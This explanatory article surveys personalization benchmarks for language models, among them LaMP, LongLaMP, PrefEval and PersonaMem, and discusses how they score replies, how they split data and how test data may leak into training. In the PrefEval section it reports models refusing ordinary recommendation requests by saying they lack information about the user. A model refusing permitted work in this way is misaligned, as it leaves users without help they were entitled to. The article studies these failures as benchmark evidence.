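# Benchmarks for personalized language model outputs from user profiles and histories

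## What a personalization benchmark tests

A personalization benchmark tests language models on items where the right answer depends on who is asking. Each item comes with a record of a person, such as reviews they have written, films they have tagged, or earlier conversations with an assistant. Researchers run a model on the items with and without that record, and use the difference in score to measure how well the model adapts to the individual.

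A personalization benchmark has to grade each reply according to who asked. *CoPA* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to explain gravity. A child needs a story about Newton's apple, and a physicist wants the formulas. An ordinary question-answering test grades every reply against one reference answer per question. If that answer is the apple story, a model loses marks for correctly giving the physicist formulas, and storing the formulas instead would penalize the right reply to the child. Accepting both answers doesn't help much, because a model could then give the child the formulas and still get full marks.

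Real askers also differ in less obvious ways. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, readers vote on answers, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Su and colleagues collected 626,786 questions from 15,963 people who had each, at least three times, accepted an answer other than the one with the most votes. Some askers probably take the first decent answer and never come back for a better one, but that can't explain most of these choices, since 72.7% of the accepted answers were posted no earlier than the top-voted ones. Votes can also keep arriving after the asker has chosen, so some of the divergence may have little to do with taste. *SE-PQA* (2023), an earlier dataset from the same network, has one answer key that counts every answer with a positive vote score as right and another that counts only the answer the asker accepted.

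### Request, profile and target

The usual notation comes from Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, in *LaMP*, a benchmark of 2023. An item has three parts: a request $x$, a profile $P_u$ of the user $u$, and a target output $y$, which is the answer the benchmark counts as right for that user. In LaMP the profile is a set of pairs,

$$P_u = \{(x_{u1}, y_{u1}), \dots, (x_{um}, y_{um})\},$$

where each pair holds an earlier input and the output that the user produced or approved. In LaMP's film-tagging task, for example, $x$ is the description of a film, $y$ is the tag this user gave it, and $P_u$ holds other films the user has tagged, with their tags.

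Personalization then means conditioning the output on $P_u$ as well as on $x$. Without a profile the model $M$ computes $\hat{y} = M(x)$, and two people who send the same words get the same reply, apart from chance variation. With one it computes $\hat{y} = M(x, P_u)$. If $\mu$ is a score for which higher is better, the profile's contribution over $n$ items is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mu\big(M(x_i, P_{u_i}),\, y_i\big) - \mu\big(M(x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

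A positive $\Delta$ doesn't show that the model used anything particular to the person, because any headline in the prompt, whoever wrote it, shows the model what headlines look like. Some researchers therefore also run the test with a stranger's profile, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In *LaMP-QA*, a benchmark of long answers to forum questions, Salemi and Zamani (2025) report that GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.468 with no profile, 0.471 with the asker's own and 0.374 with a random other user's. The average with the asker's profile was 0.097 higher than with another user's, but only 0.003 higher than with no profile.

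### How the profile reaches the model

Most of these tests supply the profile as text in the prompt, which is everything the model receives before it starts to write. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. This limit shaped the early designs. Salemi and colleagues capped inputs at 512 tokens in their training experiments on LaMP, while the average profile in the headline-writing task held 287 articles. Context windows have since grown, and *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PersonaMem benchmark, tested some models on conversation histories of about a million tokens. Long prompts still take more computation to process, and *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) notes that models tend to use very long inputs less effectively.

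The common solution to this problem is retrieval, in which a separate program ranks the profile items by how useful they seem for the current request, and only the top few go into the prompt. The ranking may use shared words, but this fails when someone asks about "a sore foot after jogging" and the useful item mentions "physio for a stress fracture". Embeddings are meant to catch such cases. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and is trained to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert}$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

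Fine-tuning changes a model's internal parameters by continuing its training on chosen examples. Developers could fine-tune a separate model for each user, but Salemi and colleagues decided against this because a service with millions of users would have to store and run millions of variants. The fine-tuned model in their results is trained on a task's examples and shared by all users, and the prompt still includes each user's profile.

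### Four meanings of success

So far $y$ has stood for "the right answer for this user". Benchmark designers have understood that phrase in at least four ways.

In LaMP and LongLaMP, a model succeeds by reproducing what the user wrote or chose, such as a journalist's headline or a reviewer's star rating. Kumar and colleagues, whose tasks include whole emails and product reviews, state the goal as maximizing the similarity between the model's text and the text the user was expected to produce. The target text or rating comes from a real person's behaviour, so nobody has to guess at it. But the journalist could have written several other headlines and been just as happy with them. Salemi and Zamani make a similar point about accepted forum answers. The accepted answer is one of many that would have suited the asker, who never saw most of them.

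Success can also mean following a preference the user stated earlier. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) test this with the PrefEval benchmark, introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* In their example, someone tells the assistant that they dislike jazz, and some time afterwards wants ideas for a trip to New Orleans. Any helpful reply that respects the preference succeeds, and it doesn't have to match a reference text. The researchers wrote the requests so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference.

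Grading free replies by hand is slow, so Zhao and colleagues used an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the reply and grading instructions and returns a verdict. They checked 200 of its verdicts themselves and found 5% wrong. They also made a multiple-choice version, in which the model picks one of four options and the score is the share of correct picks. This version is cheap to run and needs no judge. But the model is told to choose the option that fits the user's preference, so it no longer has to recall the preference unprompted. Still, Zhao and colleagues report that the results of the two versions correlate strongly.

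PersonaMem tests whether a model can respond to a user's present situation. Jiang and colleagues describe someone who says they like pizza, later discovers a gluten allergy, and then asks for food recommendations. The model has to pick the fitting reply from four options. The wrong options rely on outdated or irrelevant facts about the user, so the model must judge which facts still apply as well as remember them. Random guessing scores 25%.

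LaMP-QA measures whether an answer covers what a particular asker needed to know. Each question comes from a forum post with a title and a longer description. The model receives the title as its request, along with the asker's earlier posts, but not the description. Another model uses the description to list the points the asker wanted addressed, about five per test question, and an LLM judge grades the answer on each point. Salemi and Zamani removed purely factual questions because those have the same answer for everybody. The list can leave out needs the asker never wrote down, which seems unavoidable, so answers aren't penalized for missing them.

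Salemi and Zamani draw a line between this and the LaMP tasks that I find more useful than the differences in scoring format.

A model should sound like the user when it writes on their behalf, but when it answers their question, the answer only has to meet their needs.

A judge of general quality can't measure personalization. Su and colleagues had an LLM judge score the answer the asker accepted and the top-voted answer to the same question on a three-point scale. Even with worked examples and explicit reasoning steps, the judge gave the two answers equal scores in more than 55% of cases and scored the accepted one higher in fewer than 32%. When the judge was given a profile of the asker on six factors, such as how much complexity the person seems to tolerate, it scored the accepted answer higher in 51% to 55% of cases, but still failed to identify the asker's choice nearly half the time.

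### One user, different verdicts

Suppose a man called Tomas uses an assistant to plan his training. In April he tells it he hates gyms and only wants to exercise outdoors. In September, while asking about something else, he mentions that he has a stress fracture in his foot and that his physiotherapist allows only swimming and cycling. In October he writes, "Plan my exercise for next week."

One possible reply proposes five easy runs in the park. This reply passes if the test item records only the April preference, as a PrefEval item might, because it answers the request and avoids the gym. An item built like PersonaMem's would use this kind of outdated reply as a wrong answer option.

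Another reply, in well-written paragraphs, proposes three swims in the lake and two bike rides, and it passes both tests. But suppose Tomas had posted his question on a forum and explained underneath that he has a new baby, can't manage more than forty minutes at a time, and wants to know how he'll tell when it is safe to run again. LaMP-QA would not show the model that explanation, and the reply would score near zero because it covers none of his points. If the target is instead the line Tomas wrote in his training diary, "swim, bike, swim, bike, sulk", the reply also does badly because it shares few words with that line. A model that had picked up his diary style could do well on this last test without giving him any information about his foot.

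A claim that one model personalizes better than another is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of success. All four kinds can miss whether the user is better off than with a generic reply. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) defines success that way and observes that most earlier work measured related things, such as task performance or consistency with the profile. Participants in the study judged personalized replies no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases.

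### Where these tests come from

Scoring a system against one person's choices is older than language models. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou et al., 1994) described an early recommender system that helped readers of internet newsgroups find articles they would like. The system relied on the rule that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. The GroupLens research lab later launched MovieLens, the film site whose users supplied the tags in LaMP. In 2009 Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that beat the company's own predictions of users' film ratings by 10.06%. Contestants had more than 100 million ratings as training data. In the notation above, $x$ for this contest was a film, $P_u$ the user's past ratings and $y$ a number of stars.

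None of these systems had to write text. Personalized text generation came in with dialogue research. For *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018), Zhang, Dinan and colleagues paid crowdworkers to invent 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each. Pairs of workers then played these characters in 10,907 conversations, and models had to predict the next reply given no persona, the speaker's own, the partner's, or both. To stop models from succeeding by matching shared words alone, other workers rewrote the personas, so that "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". *Partner Matters!* (2021) points out that most later work used the persona of the person about to speak, and rarely their partner's. Giving a chatbot a consistent character in this way is a different problem from adapting to the user.

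Salemi and colleagues introduced LaMP in 2023, objecting that standard language benchmarks were "one-size-fits-all". They built its seven tasks from the records of real people, and the profile describes the person the output is for. Researchers still use LaMP. *Less Is Personal* (2026) reports results on six of the seven tasks with Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open-weight model, and *Memorilla* (2026) uses two of them alongside newer benchmarks built from chat histories.

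## Profiles made from people's own records: LaMP and LongLaMP

LaMP and LongLaMP build profiles of real people from existing archives of research papers, product reviews, news articles, emails, tweets and Reddit posts, in which each item carries the name or account number of the person behind it. Both benchmarks group the items by person and drop people who have too few. They then take an item out of each person's record and split it, using one part as the request and the other as the target output. The rest of what the person wrote or chose becomes the profile.

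### From a database record to a test item

LongLaMP's abstract-writing task starts from the Citation Network Dataset, which covers 5,259,858 scientific papers with 29 fields for each. Kumar and colleagues kept six fields: identifier, title, abstract, authors, year and language. They removed papers that were not in English or had no title, abstract or year, grouped the rest by author, and kept only authors with at least 70 publications.

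One paper kept after this filtering is "Reactive and dynamic local search for max-clique", about algorithms that look for the largest group of mutually connected points in a network. Its abstract is the target output, and its title is part of the request. Kumar and colleagues thought a title alone might not give enough information about a paper's methods and contributions, so they also prompted a language model to list five short keywords for the abstract's main findings and claims. The finished request is for an abstract with that title, using these items: algorithmic building blocks, maximum clique problem, dynamic local search, long-term memory, and implementation and scalability.

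The author's other papers, each with its title, abstract and year, form the profile.

### The eleven tasks

In three of LaMP's seven tasks, the model picks from a fixed set of answers, and in the other four it writes a line or two. LongLaMP's four tasks call for longer texts, averaging from about 93 tokens for an email to about 305 for a review. The table gives figures from Salemi and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues for the user split, in which no test user appears in the training data. Profile size is the mean number of past items.

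| Task | Source | Request contains | Target output | Profile size | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LaMP** | | | | | |
| Citation choice | Citation Network Dataset | Title of the user's paper, two candidate references | The reference the paper cites | 91 | 2,500 |
| Film tag | MovieLens, The Movie Database | Film description, 15 tags | The tag the user gave | 159 | 870 |
| Product rating | Amazon reviews | Review text | The user's 1–5 rating | 188 | 2,500 |
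| News headline | HuffPost | Article text | Published headline | 287 | 2,376 |
| Paper title | Citation Network Dataset | Abstract | Published title | 90 | 2,500 |
| Email subject | Avocado emails | Email text | Subject line | 81 | 1,246 |
| Tweet paraphrase | Sentiment140 | ChatGPT's rewording of a tweet | The original tweet | 18 | 1,496 |
| **LongLaMP** | | | | | |
| Email | Avocado emails | Subject, 20–30% of the text | The completed email | 86 | 823 |
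| Abstract | Citation Network Dataset | Title, five keywords | Published abstract | 120 | 4,560 |
| Product review | Amazon reviews | Product description, rating, summary | The user's review | 34 | 1,822 |
| Reddit post | Reddit TL;DR | The author's own summary | The full post | 50 | 2,453 |

Some of these tasks are not quite what their names suggest. In citation choice, the wrong option is a paper that one of the first author's co-authors has cited but the first author has not, so it usually comes from a neighbouring topic. The film task uses only the 15 most common of more than a thousand MovieLens tags. Its official prompt, which *Less Is Personal* reproduces, includes the tags "dystopia", "based on a book", "comedy" and "dark comedy". A film can be both a dystopia and based on a book, so the model often has to guess which of several true tags the user chose. The "article" in the headline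 task averages only about 30 words or tokens, which is closer to the summary at the top of a news story than to a full story.

Some of LongLaMP's counts are inconsistent. For abstracts, the appendix lists 3,454 test items and the main table lists 4,560. The larger figure fits the 60-20-20 split that Kumar and colleagues describe. For reviews, they start with 24,552 users and remove what they call a very small subset with fewer than four reviews in the profile, yet the final sets total 18,393.

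There can also be far more test items than people. In the film task, each film that a person tagged can become a separate item. For *Heirloom*, a paper about keeping a phone's personalization through model upgrades, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) merged entries whose histories overlapped by more than half and found that their film data came from 50 people. One of them had tagged 3,190 films and accounted for 56% of the test items among the 20 most active, so an ordinary average over items would mostly have reflected that person. Chen and colleagues left that person out of their main results and averaged each remaining person's scores before averaging across people.

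LongLaMP's email task has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its source yielded only 279 senders, and about 15% of them went into the test set, so roughly 40 people wrote all 823 test emails.

The Reddit task seems to contain an even odder user. The mean profile holds 50 posts, but the standard deviation is about 2,899. With 16,347 items in the task, a single account with some 370,000 posts would produce that spread on its own, and the same calculation on the task's other version gives an account of almost exactly the same size. Kumar and colleagues don't comment on it. Reddit shows posts from deleted accounts under one shared label, so this account may well combine posts from thousands of people. Without it, the mean profile would hold about 28 posts.

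### New people and later items

Both benchmarks come in two versions. The user split divides people into training, validation and test groups. The validation group is the one researchers use to choose settings before the final test. The time split divides each person's items by date. The newest items become test requests, older ones serve for validation and training, and the oldest form the profile. In LaMP's film, headline and email tasks, the newest 10% of a person's items go to testing, the next 10% to validation, the next 20% to training and the oldest 60% to the profile. The other LaMP tasks use one item per person for each of testing, validation and training.

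The user split tests whether a model trained on some users can make use of the profiles of users it hasn't seen. The LongLaMP download page calls this "cold start", a recommender-systems term for users the system knows almost nothing about. The term is misleading here because the test users have long records. Salemi and colleagues required at least 50 papers from a researcher and 100 reviews from a shopper. A good score on those tasks is therefore little evidence of how well a model would serve a new user with almost no history. The headline task comes closest to testing that, since it includes journalists with as few as four articles.

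Chen and colleagues note that some films recur across LaMP users, so even when the training and test sets contain different people, a model may be tested on a film that appeared in training with another person's tag. It could do well by learning the film's usual tag.

A subtler problem with the user split is that, in most tasks, a profile can include items written after the target. The designers pick the target at random from a person's record and put the person's other items in the profile. A model might then write a 2009 abstract with help from the 2012 paper that extended it. An email profile could hold a later message from the same thread, with the same subject line, and the filtering that Salemi and colleagues describe would not remove it. The time split keeps later items out, but earlier messages from the thread can remain.

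The LaMP group preferred the time split in a follow-up paper, *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024), because a real assistant can only draw on documents the person has already written. The researchers also wanted to test whether recent documents help more than old ones. But under a time split, the test users also appear in the training data. A model fine-tuned on that data may have already learned some of their habits, so its score doesn't reliably predict how well it would do with new users. Papers also carry only a year, so those from the same year have no clear order.

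The Reddit archive has no dates, so Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned one post per author to each of the training, validation and test sets. Their results tables and the download page still list this version under "temporal". It can show how a model performs on authors included in its training data, but not whether the model adapts as an author's writing changes. Chen and colleagues also found no usable dates in their copy of the film data, and shuffled it.

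LaMP scores from different papers may come from different tests, so they are hard to compare unless one paper reran the other's method on the same data. The organizers do not release the test answers, so *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) reports results on the validation sets, with the time split. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) uses an updated version of the film task.

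### Who the user is

In all eleven tasks, the "user" is an author, shopper, film fan or email sender, not someone asking an assistant a question. The email tasks are closest to something people want from an assistant, since a busy person might want a draft in their own voice. The film task is to predict a judgment the person has already made.

Of LaMP's tasks, headline generation most clearly personalizes for the author rather than the reader. If a journalist likes headlines that tease the reader and hold back the answer, a model scores well by doing the same, even if a reader would rather learn the news from the headline. Salemi and colleagues make this distinction themselves when they contrast their task with PENS, a 2021 dataset of personalized headlines built from the behaviour of Microsoft News users.

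The named author may not have written the text. Salemi and colleagues assign a news article with several authors to the first one, and at many publications an editor writes the headline. The problem is worse for scientific papers. Kumar and colleagues justify the abstract-generation task by saying that each researcher has a unique writing style, but they select people with 70 or more publications. Many such people run laboratories in which students and junior colleagues draft the abstracts, so their profiles may capture a field's vocabulary or a laboratory's habits better than any one person's prose.

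The minimum record lengths also favour people who publish, review or post a lot. Salemi and colleagues note that none of their sources gives demographic details, and all the text is in English. Researchers therefore cannot use LaMP to check whether models imitate some groups better than others.

### What the request gives away

The request for the max-clique abstract contains five keywords or phrases. The first four appear word for word in the published abstract, as do both nouns in the fifth, "implementation" and "scalability". LongLaMP's scores reward words shared with the published text, so a model gets credit for putting the request's phrases into sentences, whether or not it uses the profile.

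Each request in the review task supplies the product description, the reviewer's rating and the reviewer's own summary, so the model doesn't have to work out from past reviews whether the person would like the product. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, a reader reviews *Alpha Goddess*, a novel that brings Hindu gods into the present day. The reader loved the cover and the premise, but couldn't keep the factions apart and complained that the heroine kept stopping to chat during the final battle.

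Yet the complaint about chatting would be very hard to predict from the person's other reviews. The designers therefore faced a tradeoff. With a short request, much of the target consists of facts the model cannot know. A fuller request makes the task feasible but leaves the profile less to contribute.

In the email task, part of the request is the user's own prose. The model gets the subject and between 20% and 30% of the real email, which may already show whether the sender is being formal or chatty in that message. So even the non-personalized baseline, which has no profile, gets a sample of the person's writing, and arguably the most relevant one. The same is true to a lesser degree of the Reddit task, where the author also wrote the summary given to the model.

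Tweet paraphrasing separates content from style more neatly. Salemi and colleagues had ChatGPT reword a tweet, gave the rewording to the model, and set the original as the target. One example ends "I get out at 335". A rewording would normally keep the time, so the model has to recover the sender's way of typing, including the missing colon, and the profile is the natural source for that. However, the request already contains most of the answer. Their small model fine-tuned without profiles scored 0.509 on tweets in ROUGE-1, a measure of shared single words, against 0.153 on headlines. The gap reflects how much of the target each request contains and does not measure personalization.

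Product rating has the same weakness. The text of a review usually reveals roughly how many stars its writer gave, and the same small model, again without profiles, missed the true rating by only 0.275 stars on average. A profile can mostly help only where reviewers use the same words for different ratings, as when a generous reviewer and a strict one both write "pretty good".

A high absolute score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of personalization. A comparison with the non-personalized baseline is still fair, because both runs get the same request.

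### Text the model may have seen before

Most of LaMP and LongLaMP comes from public web text, which developers also use to train language models, so a model may have read the target output before the test. Salemi and colleagues warn that LaMP scores may overstate how well models do on unseen cases. For example, few current language models would need the author's profile to produce "Attention Is All You Need", which their paper uses to illustrate the title task. It is the title of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of these models.

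Any recent model could have trained on both the tweet collection, which dates from 2009, and the Amazon collection, which dates from 2019. The time split does not prevent this, because it only orders each person's items relative to each other, and even the newest items are now old.

LaMP's email-subject task and LongLaMP's email task use the Avocado Research Email Collection, a set of company emails that researchers can obtain only under a restrictive agreement. Both teams included the emails because they infer from the access rules that model developers are unlikely to have trained on them, which seems reasonable. But the same rules make the emails hard to use. Kumar and colleagues did not run GPT-3.5 on them because the data is private, and Salemi and colleagues report no GPT-3.5 result for them either. LongLaMP's download page offers only sample identifiers and code that rebuilds the task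 for anyone who gets access.

Later researchers often skip LaMP's email task. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* and *PRISP* (2026) leave it out for lack of access to the data, and *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* also uses only the six public tasks. Much of the recent work therefore lacks the one safeguard against leakage.

The best evidence on how much models have memorized concerns MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings from the same site as LaMP's film tags. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tested GPT and Llama models on it. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorization rates for this dataset of 80.76% for GPT-4 and 12.9% for Llama 3.1 405B.

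*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) reports a far lower figure from a different test. It gave three models everything in a person's history except the last item and asked for that item. The models got it right in 0.03% to 0.22% of cases on MovieLens-1M, and the paper measured no memorization on two other datasets, of books and beauty products. The models were different, so this doesn't invalidate the GPT-4 figure. But a model can memorize a database's list of films without memorizing which film a particular user rated next.

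That difference makes leakage much more likely in LaMP's headline and paper-title tasks than in its film-tagging task. A model could reproduce a public headline or title it had memorized along with the article or abstract in the request, but for a film tag it would need to have memorized one person's choice. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) uses the product-rating task partly because an answer from one to five, with no free text, leaves little room for leakage.

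Leakage may affect a comparison between two methods even when both use the same model. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026), which uses public Amazon and Google reviews, argues that memorized text may inflate absolute scores but is less likely to explain the whole gain over other methods. For LaMP, the direction of the error is hard to predict. A model that has memorized a headline scores well without the profile, which would make the profile look less useful than it is. But a journalist's earlier headlines might have the opposite effect by helping the model identify the journalist and reproduce the memorized headline.

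In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leakage by deliberately contaminating a model. They fine-tuned the open model Vicuna-7B on a tenth of a recommendation dataset, including test items, mixed with six times as much data from unrelated sources. Then they built the same seven recommenders on both the clean and contaminated models. On both datasets they tried, contamination improved three recommenders and made four worse, so leakage can change how methods rank.

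On the Amazon book data, the AUC of the recommender BinLLM (roughly the chance that it ranks an item the person liked above one they didn't) fell from 0.821 to 0.746, while PersonPrompt's rose from 0.721 to 0.771, overtaking BinLLM. Most of the planted data was unrelated to the test, which may account for some of the losses, and results for recommending books may not apply to writing headlines. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that contamination leaves the ranking of methods unchanged.

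*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* recommends testing on data released after a model's training cutoff, or on newly collected private logs. The public parts of LaMP and LongLaMP are fixed archives, so they can't provide either for current models.

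## Preferences stated earlier in a conversation: PrefEval

PrefEval tests models as assistants answering a user's questions, a role that LaMP and LongLaMP mostly leave out. The user reveals a preference, the conversation moves on to other subjects, and then the user asks for a recommendation that should take the preference into account. The preferences don't belong to real people, but the designers therefore know exactly what the model should consider and can put as much conversation as they like between the preference and the query.

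### How the items work

Zhao and colleagues built 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later query. They drafted the pairs with GPT-4 and two Claude models and filtered them by hand. The pairs cover 20 everyday topics, including restaurants, hotels, pets, cars and working habits. Each pair comes in three forms, which makes 3,000 items.

In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence, such as "I dislike eating seafood due to an allergy." In the choice form, the user asks a related question, the assistant offers several options, and the user accepts or rejects some of them. For example, a user offered four dinners might reject the seafood platter and accept the others. In the persona form, the user plays an invented character, such as a retired postal worker, and mentions the preference in a single sentence of a longer chat about something else. The chat lasts four to eight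 turns, each made up of one user message and its reply.

In the choice form, the user's preference is sometimes ambiguous. A person who rejects a seafood platter may have an allergy, or may have eaten fish for lunch. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a preference inferred from a choice may be wrong. They consider this error acceptable because the strongest method they tested still scored around 90% when the query came soon after the choice.

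PrefEval separates the preference from the query with unrelated turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and 25 language models. This filler can reach about 100,000 tokens. The preference normally comes at the start and the query at the end, so the amount of filler sets the distance between them.

Amazon Science's *PrefEval Benchmark*, the page that accompanies the data, describes every query as one where a generic response is "highly likely to violate the preference", as with the New Orleans question from the user who doesn't like jazz. A model that ignores the preference should therefore score close to zero, which is an advantage over the LaMP tasks in which the request reveals much of the answer. But because every query needs the preference, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can avoid applying a preference when it isn't relevant, as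 *PairPref* (2026) points out.

### Four questions about each reply

The LLM judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, checks whether a reply breaks the preference, acknowledges it, makes up a preference the user doesn't have, and is helpful. Each check is a yes-or-no question with its own prompt. Fixed rules then use the answers to sort errors into four types.

| Error | Breaks the preference | Acknowledges it | Makes one up | Helpful |
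|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware violation | Yes | No | Not considered | Yes |
| Hallucinated preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistency | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unhelpful reply | No | Yes or no | Not considered | No |

In the New Orleans case, a model makes an unaware violation if it recommends a jazz club without comment. It is inconsistent if it promises to avoid jazz and then suggests a jazz brunch. It hallucinates a preference if it recommends the club on the false grounds that the user loves live brass bands. An unhelpful reply might apologize for not knowing the user's tastes and recommend nothing.

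A reply with none of these errors counts as correct. It doesn't have to mention the preference, so a list of gardens and museums passes even if the model never used the remark about jazz. The judge also doesn't check facts, so a reply that recommends a nonexistent restaurant can pass. The rules don't cover replies that both break the preference and are unhelpful. Read literally, they would count such replies as correct, though these are probably rare.

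A hand check of the judge's verdicts found a 5% error rate. This is small compared with a gap between 13% and 99%, but it matters much more when comparing two models that score 6% and 9%.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between multiple-choice and free-text results, calculated over six models, five methods and 12 distances. Much of the agreement probably comes from both scores falling as the conversation gets longer, so the correlation is weaker evidence of which model is better at a given distance. After ten turns of filler with the default prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first of the six models in multiple choice with 74%, but fourth in free text with 13%. Mistral 7B scored 57% in multiple choice and 17% in free text.

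Guessing may also raise the multiple-choice scores. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite similar four-option questions from its own benchmark, RealPref, without any conversation. The model still beat the 25% expected from chance. In one question, three options were routine workouts and the fourth was a community dance event. A model can pick out the dance event because it differs from the other three, without knowing that the user dislikes routine workouts. PrefEval's questions are likely to have the same weakness, since their wrong options also all conflict with the user's preference.

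### Distance and a one-line reminder

The original results come from models released in late 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date. Under the default prompt, six models answered correctly in 62% to 80% of cases when the preference was explicit and almost nothing separated it from the query. Accuracy fell to between 18% and 32% with five turns of filler, and to between 10% and 17% with ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens. At 300 turns, Zhao and colleagues tested only the two Claude 3 models, which scored 8% and 7%.

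Those last scores are probably close to what a model would get by ignoring the preference. At 300 turns, Zhao and colleagues report scores for Claude 3 Sonnet of 2% on travel activities, 21% on pets and 22% on educational resources, so the questions seem more likely to lead a model to violate the preference in some topics than in others.

The researchers then followed the query with a reminder to take the earlier discussion into account and "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference". Across all 20 topics, this raised Claude 3 Sonnet's score at ten turns from 13% to 99%. The reminder usually worked better than having the model criticize and revise its own reply, or showing it five worked examples. For most models, retrieving earlier turns (covered in a later section) worked at least as well as the reminder.

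Zhao and colleagues tested more models, some from 2025, on explicit preferences about restaurants. The table gives the share of correct free-text replies.

| Model | 10 turns, default | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, default | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
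| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 23% | 98% | 2% | 54% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

The restaurant topic has only 56 queries, so one reply changes a score by almost two percentage points. It is also a hard topic. With the reminder at 300 turns, Claude 3 Haiku scored 2% on restaurants, compared with an average of 32% across all topics.

Still, the gaps in the table are far too large to be noise, and they distinguish failing to find a preference from failing to apply it, which look the same to a user. At ten turns, a one-line reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7% to 91%, so the model could find the preference but didn't apply it without a prompt. At 300 turns the same reminder made no useful difference, which suggests that Gemini could no longer find the preference. With the reminder, o1-preview scored 98% at 300 turns, compared with 14% by default, so it could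 still find the preference. A larger context window or a better memory would do little for o1-preview here, since its problem is that it doesn't reliably check its advice against what the user has said unless reminded.

The results for implied preferences are similar. When the query came right after the persona-driven chat, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 19% by default and 93% with the reminder. The model could infer the preference from a passing remark, but without the reminder it rarely applied that preference to its advice. At about 100,000 tokens with the reminder, it scored 55% or 56% on all three forms of preference, so the form no longer made much difference.

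The reminder doesn't test memory alone, because it also tells the model that there is a preference to look for. A low score with the reminder also doesn't prove that a model has forgotten. Ten turns is very little to remember, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 45% at that length, while the older Claude 3 Sonnet scored 96% on the same restaurant queries. Zhao and colleagues found that many of Claude 3 Sonnet's remaining errors under such prompts were refusals, in which it said it lacked information about the user's preferences. More frequent refusals might explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

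In another experiment, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first preference more often when the user stated further ones on other topics, up to 20 in all. Both Claude 3 models also followed a preference better when the user had earlier stated a conflicting one. Memory limits alone don't explain these results, since extra preferences should then lower performance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that repeated preferences lead the model to treat all of them as constraints on its answers.

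### Training a model to do without the reminder

Fine-tuning can build the reminder's effect into the model. Zhao and colleagues had Mistral 7B answer queries with the reminder and no filler. They then trained the same model to give those answers without the reminder, in three versions with zero, five or ten turns of filler before the query. They trained on 80% of the topics and tested on the rest.

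With the default prompt, the trained model beat every method tested on the original model, including retrieval. The version trained with ten turns of filler also followed preferences much better at 70 turns than the versions trained with less. Mistral had written the training answers itself, so it could already produce answers that respected the preference. The training mainly taught it to do so without being asked, and to use preferences stated further back in the conversation.

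The filler may account for some of the gain at long distances. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), which also trains models on PrefEval, notes that the benchmark uses the same filler in every item. A model could learn to recognize and skip it, so the paper draws different filler for each example.

### Is it only a search task?

In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object to the whole design, arguing that planting a preference among irrelevant conversations reduces the task to finding a needle in a haystack. Real preferences emerge gradually, as people react to suggestions and change their requests. They are also mixed in with other conversations about the same person's life, which makes them harder to distinguish.

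The objection is strong against the multiple-choice version and any run with the reminder, since both cue the model to look for a preference, but it is weaker against free text with the default prompt. If finding the preference were the only difficulty at ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could not have gained 84 points from a reminder that gave neither the preference nor its location. Liu and colleagues are still right that PrefEval's filler is an easy distraction, because it comes from strangers' conversations and contains nothing else about the user.

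*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead fills the history with the user's own affairs. Each of its 756 histories contains eight earlier sessions with an assistant, totaling about 8,200 tokens. A preference applies only in a certain context. For example, a researcher wants classical methods in a paper written with Dr. Chen and computational methods in a paper written with Dr. Park. The user, played by a language model, never states the preference outright but hints at what is wrong with each reply until one satisfies it. The tested model then receives a new request and must either state the preference that applies or write a reply that satisfies it.

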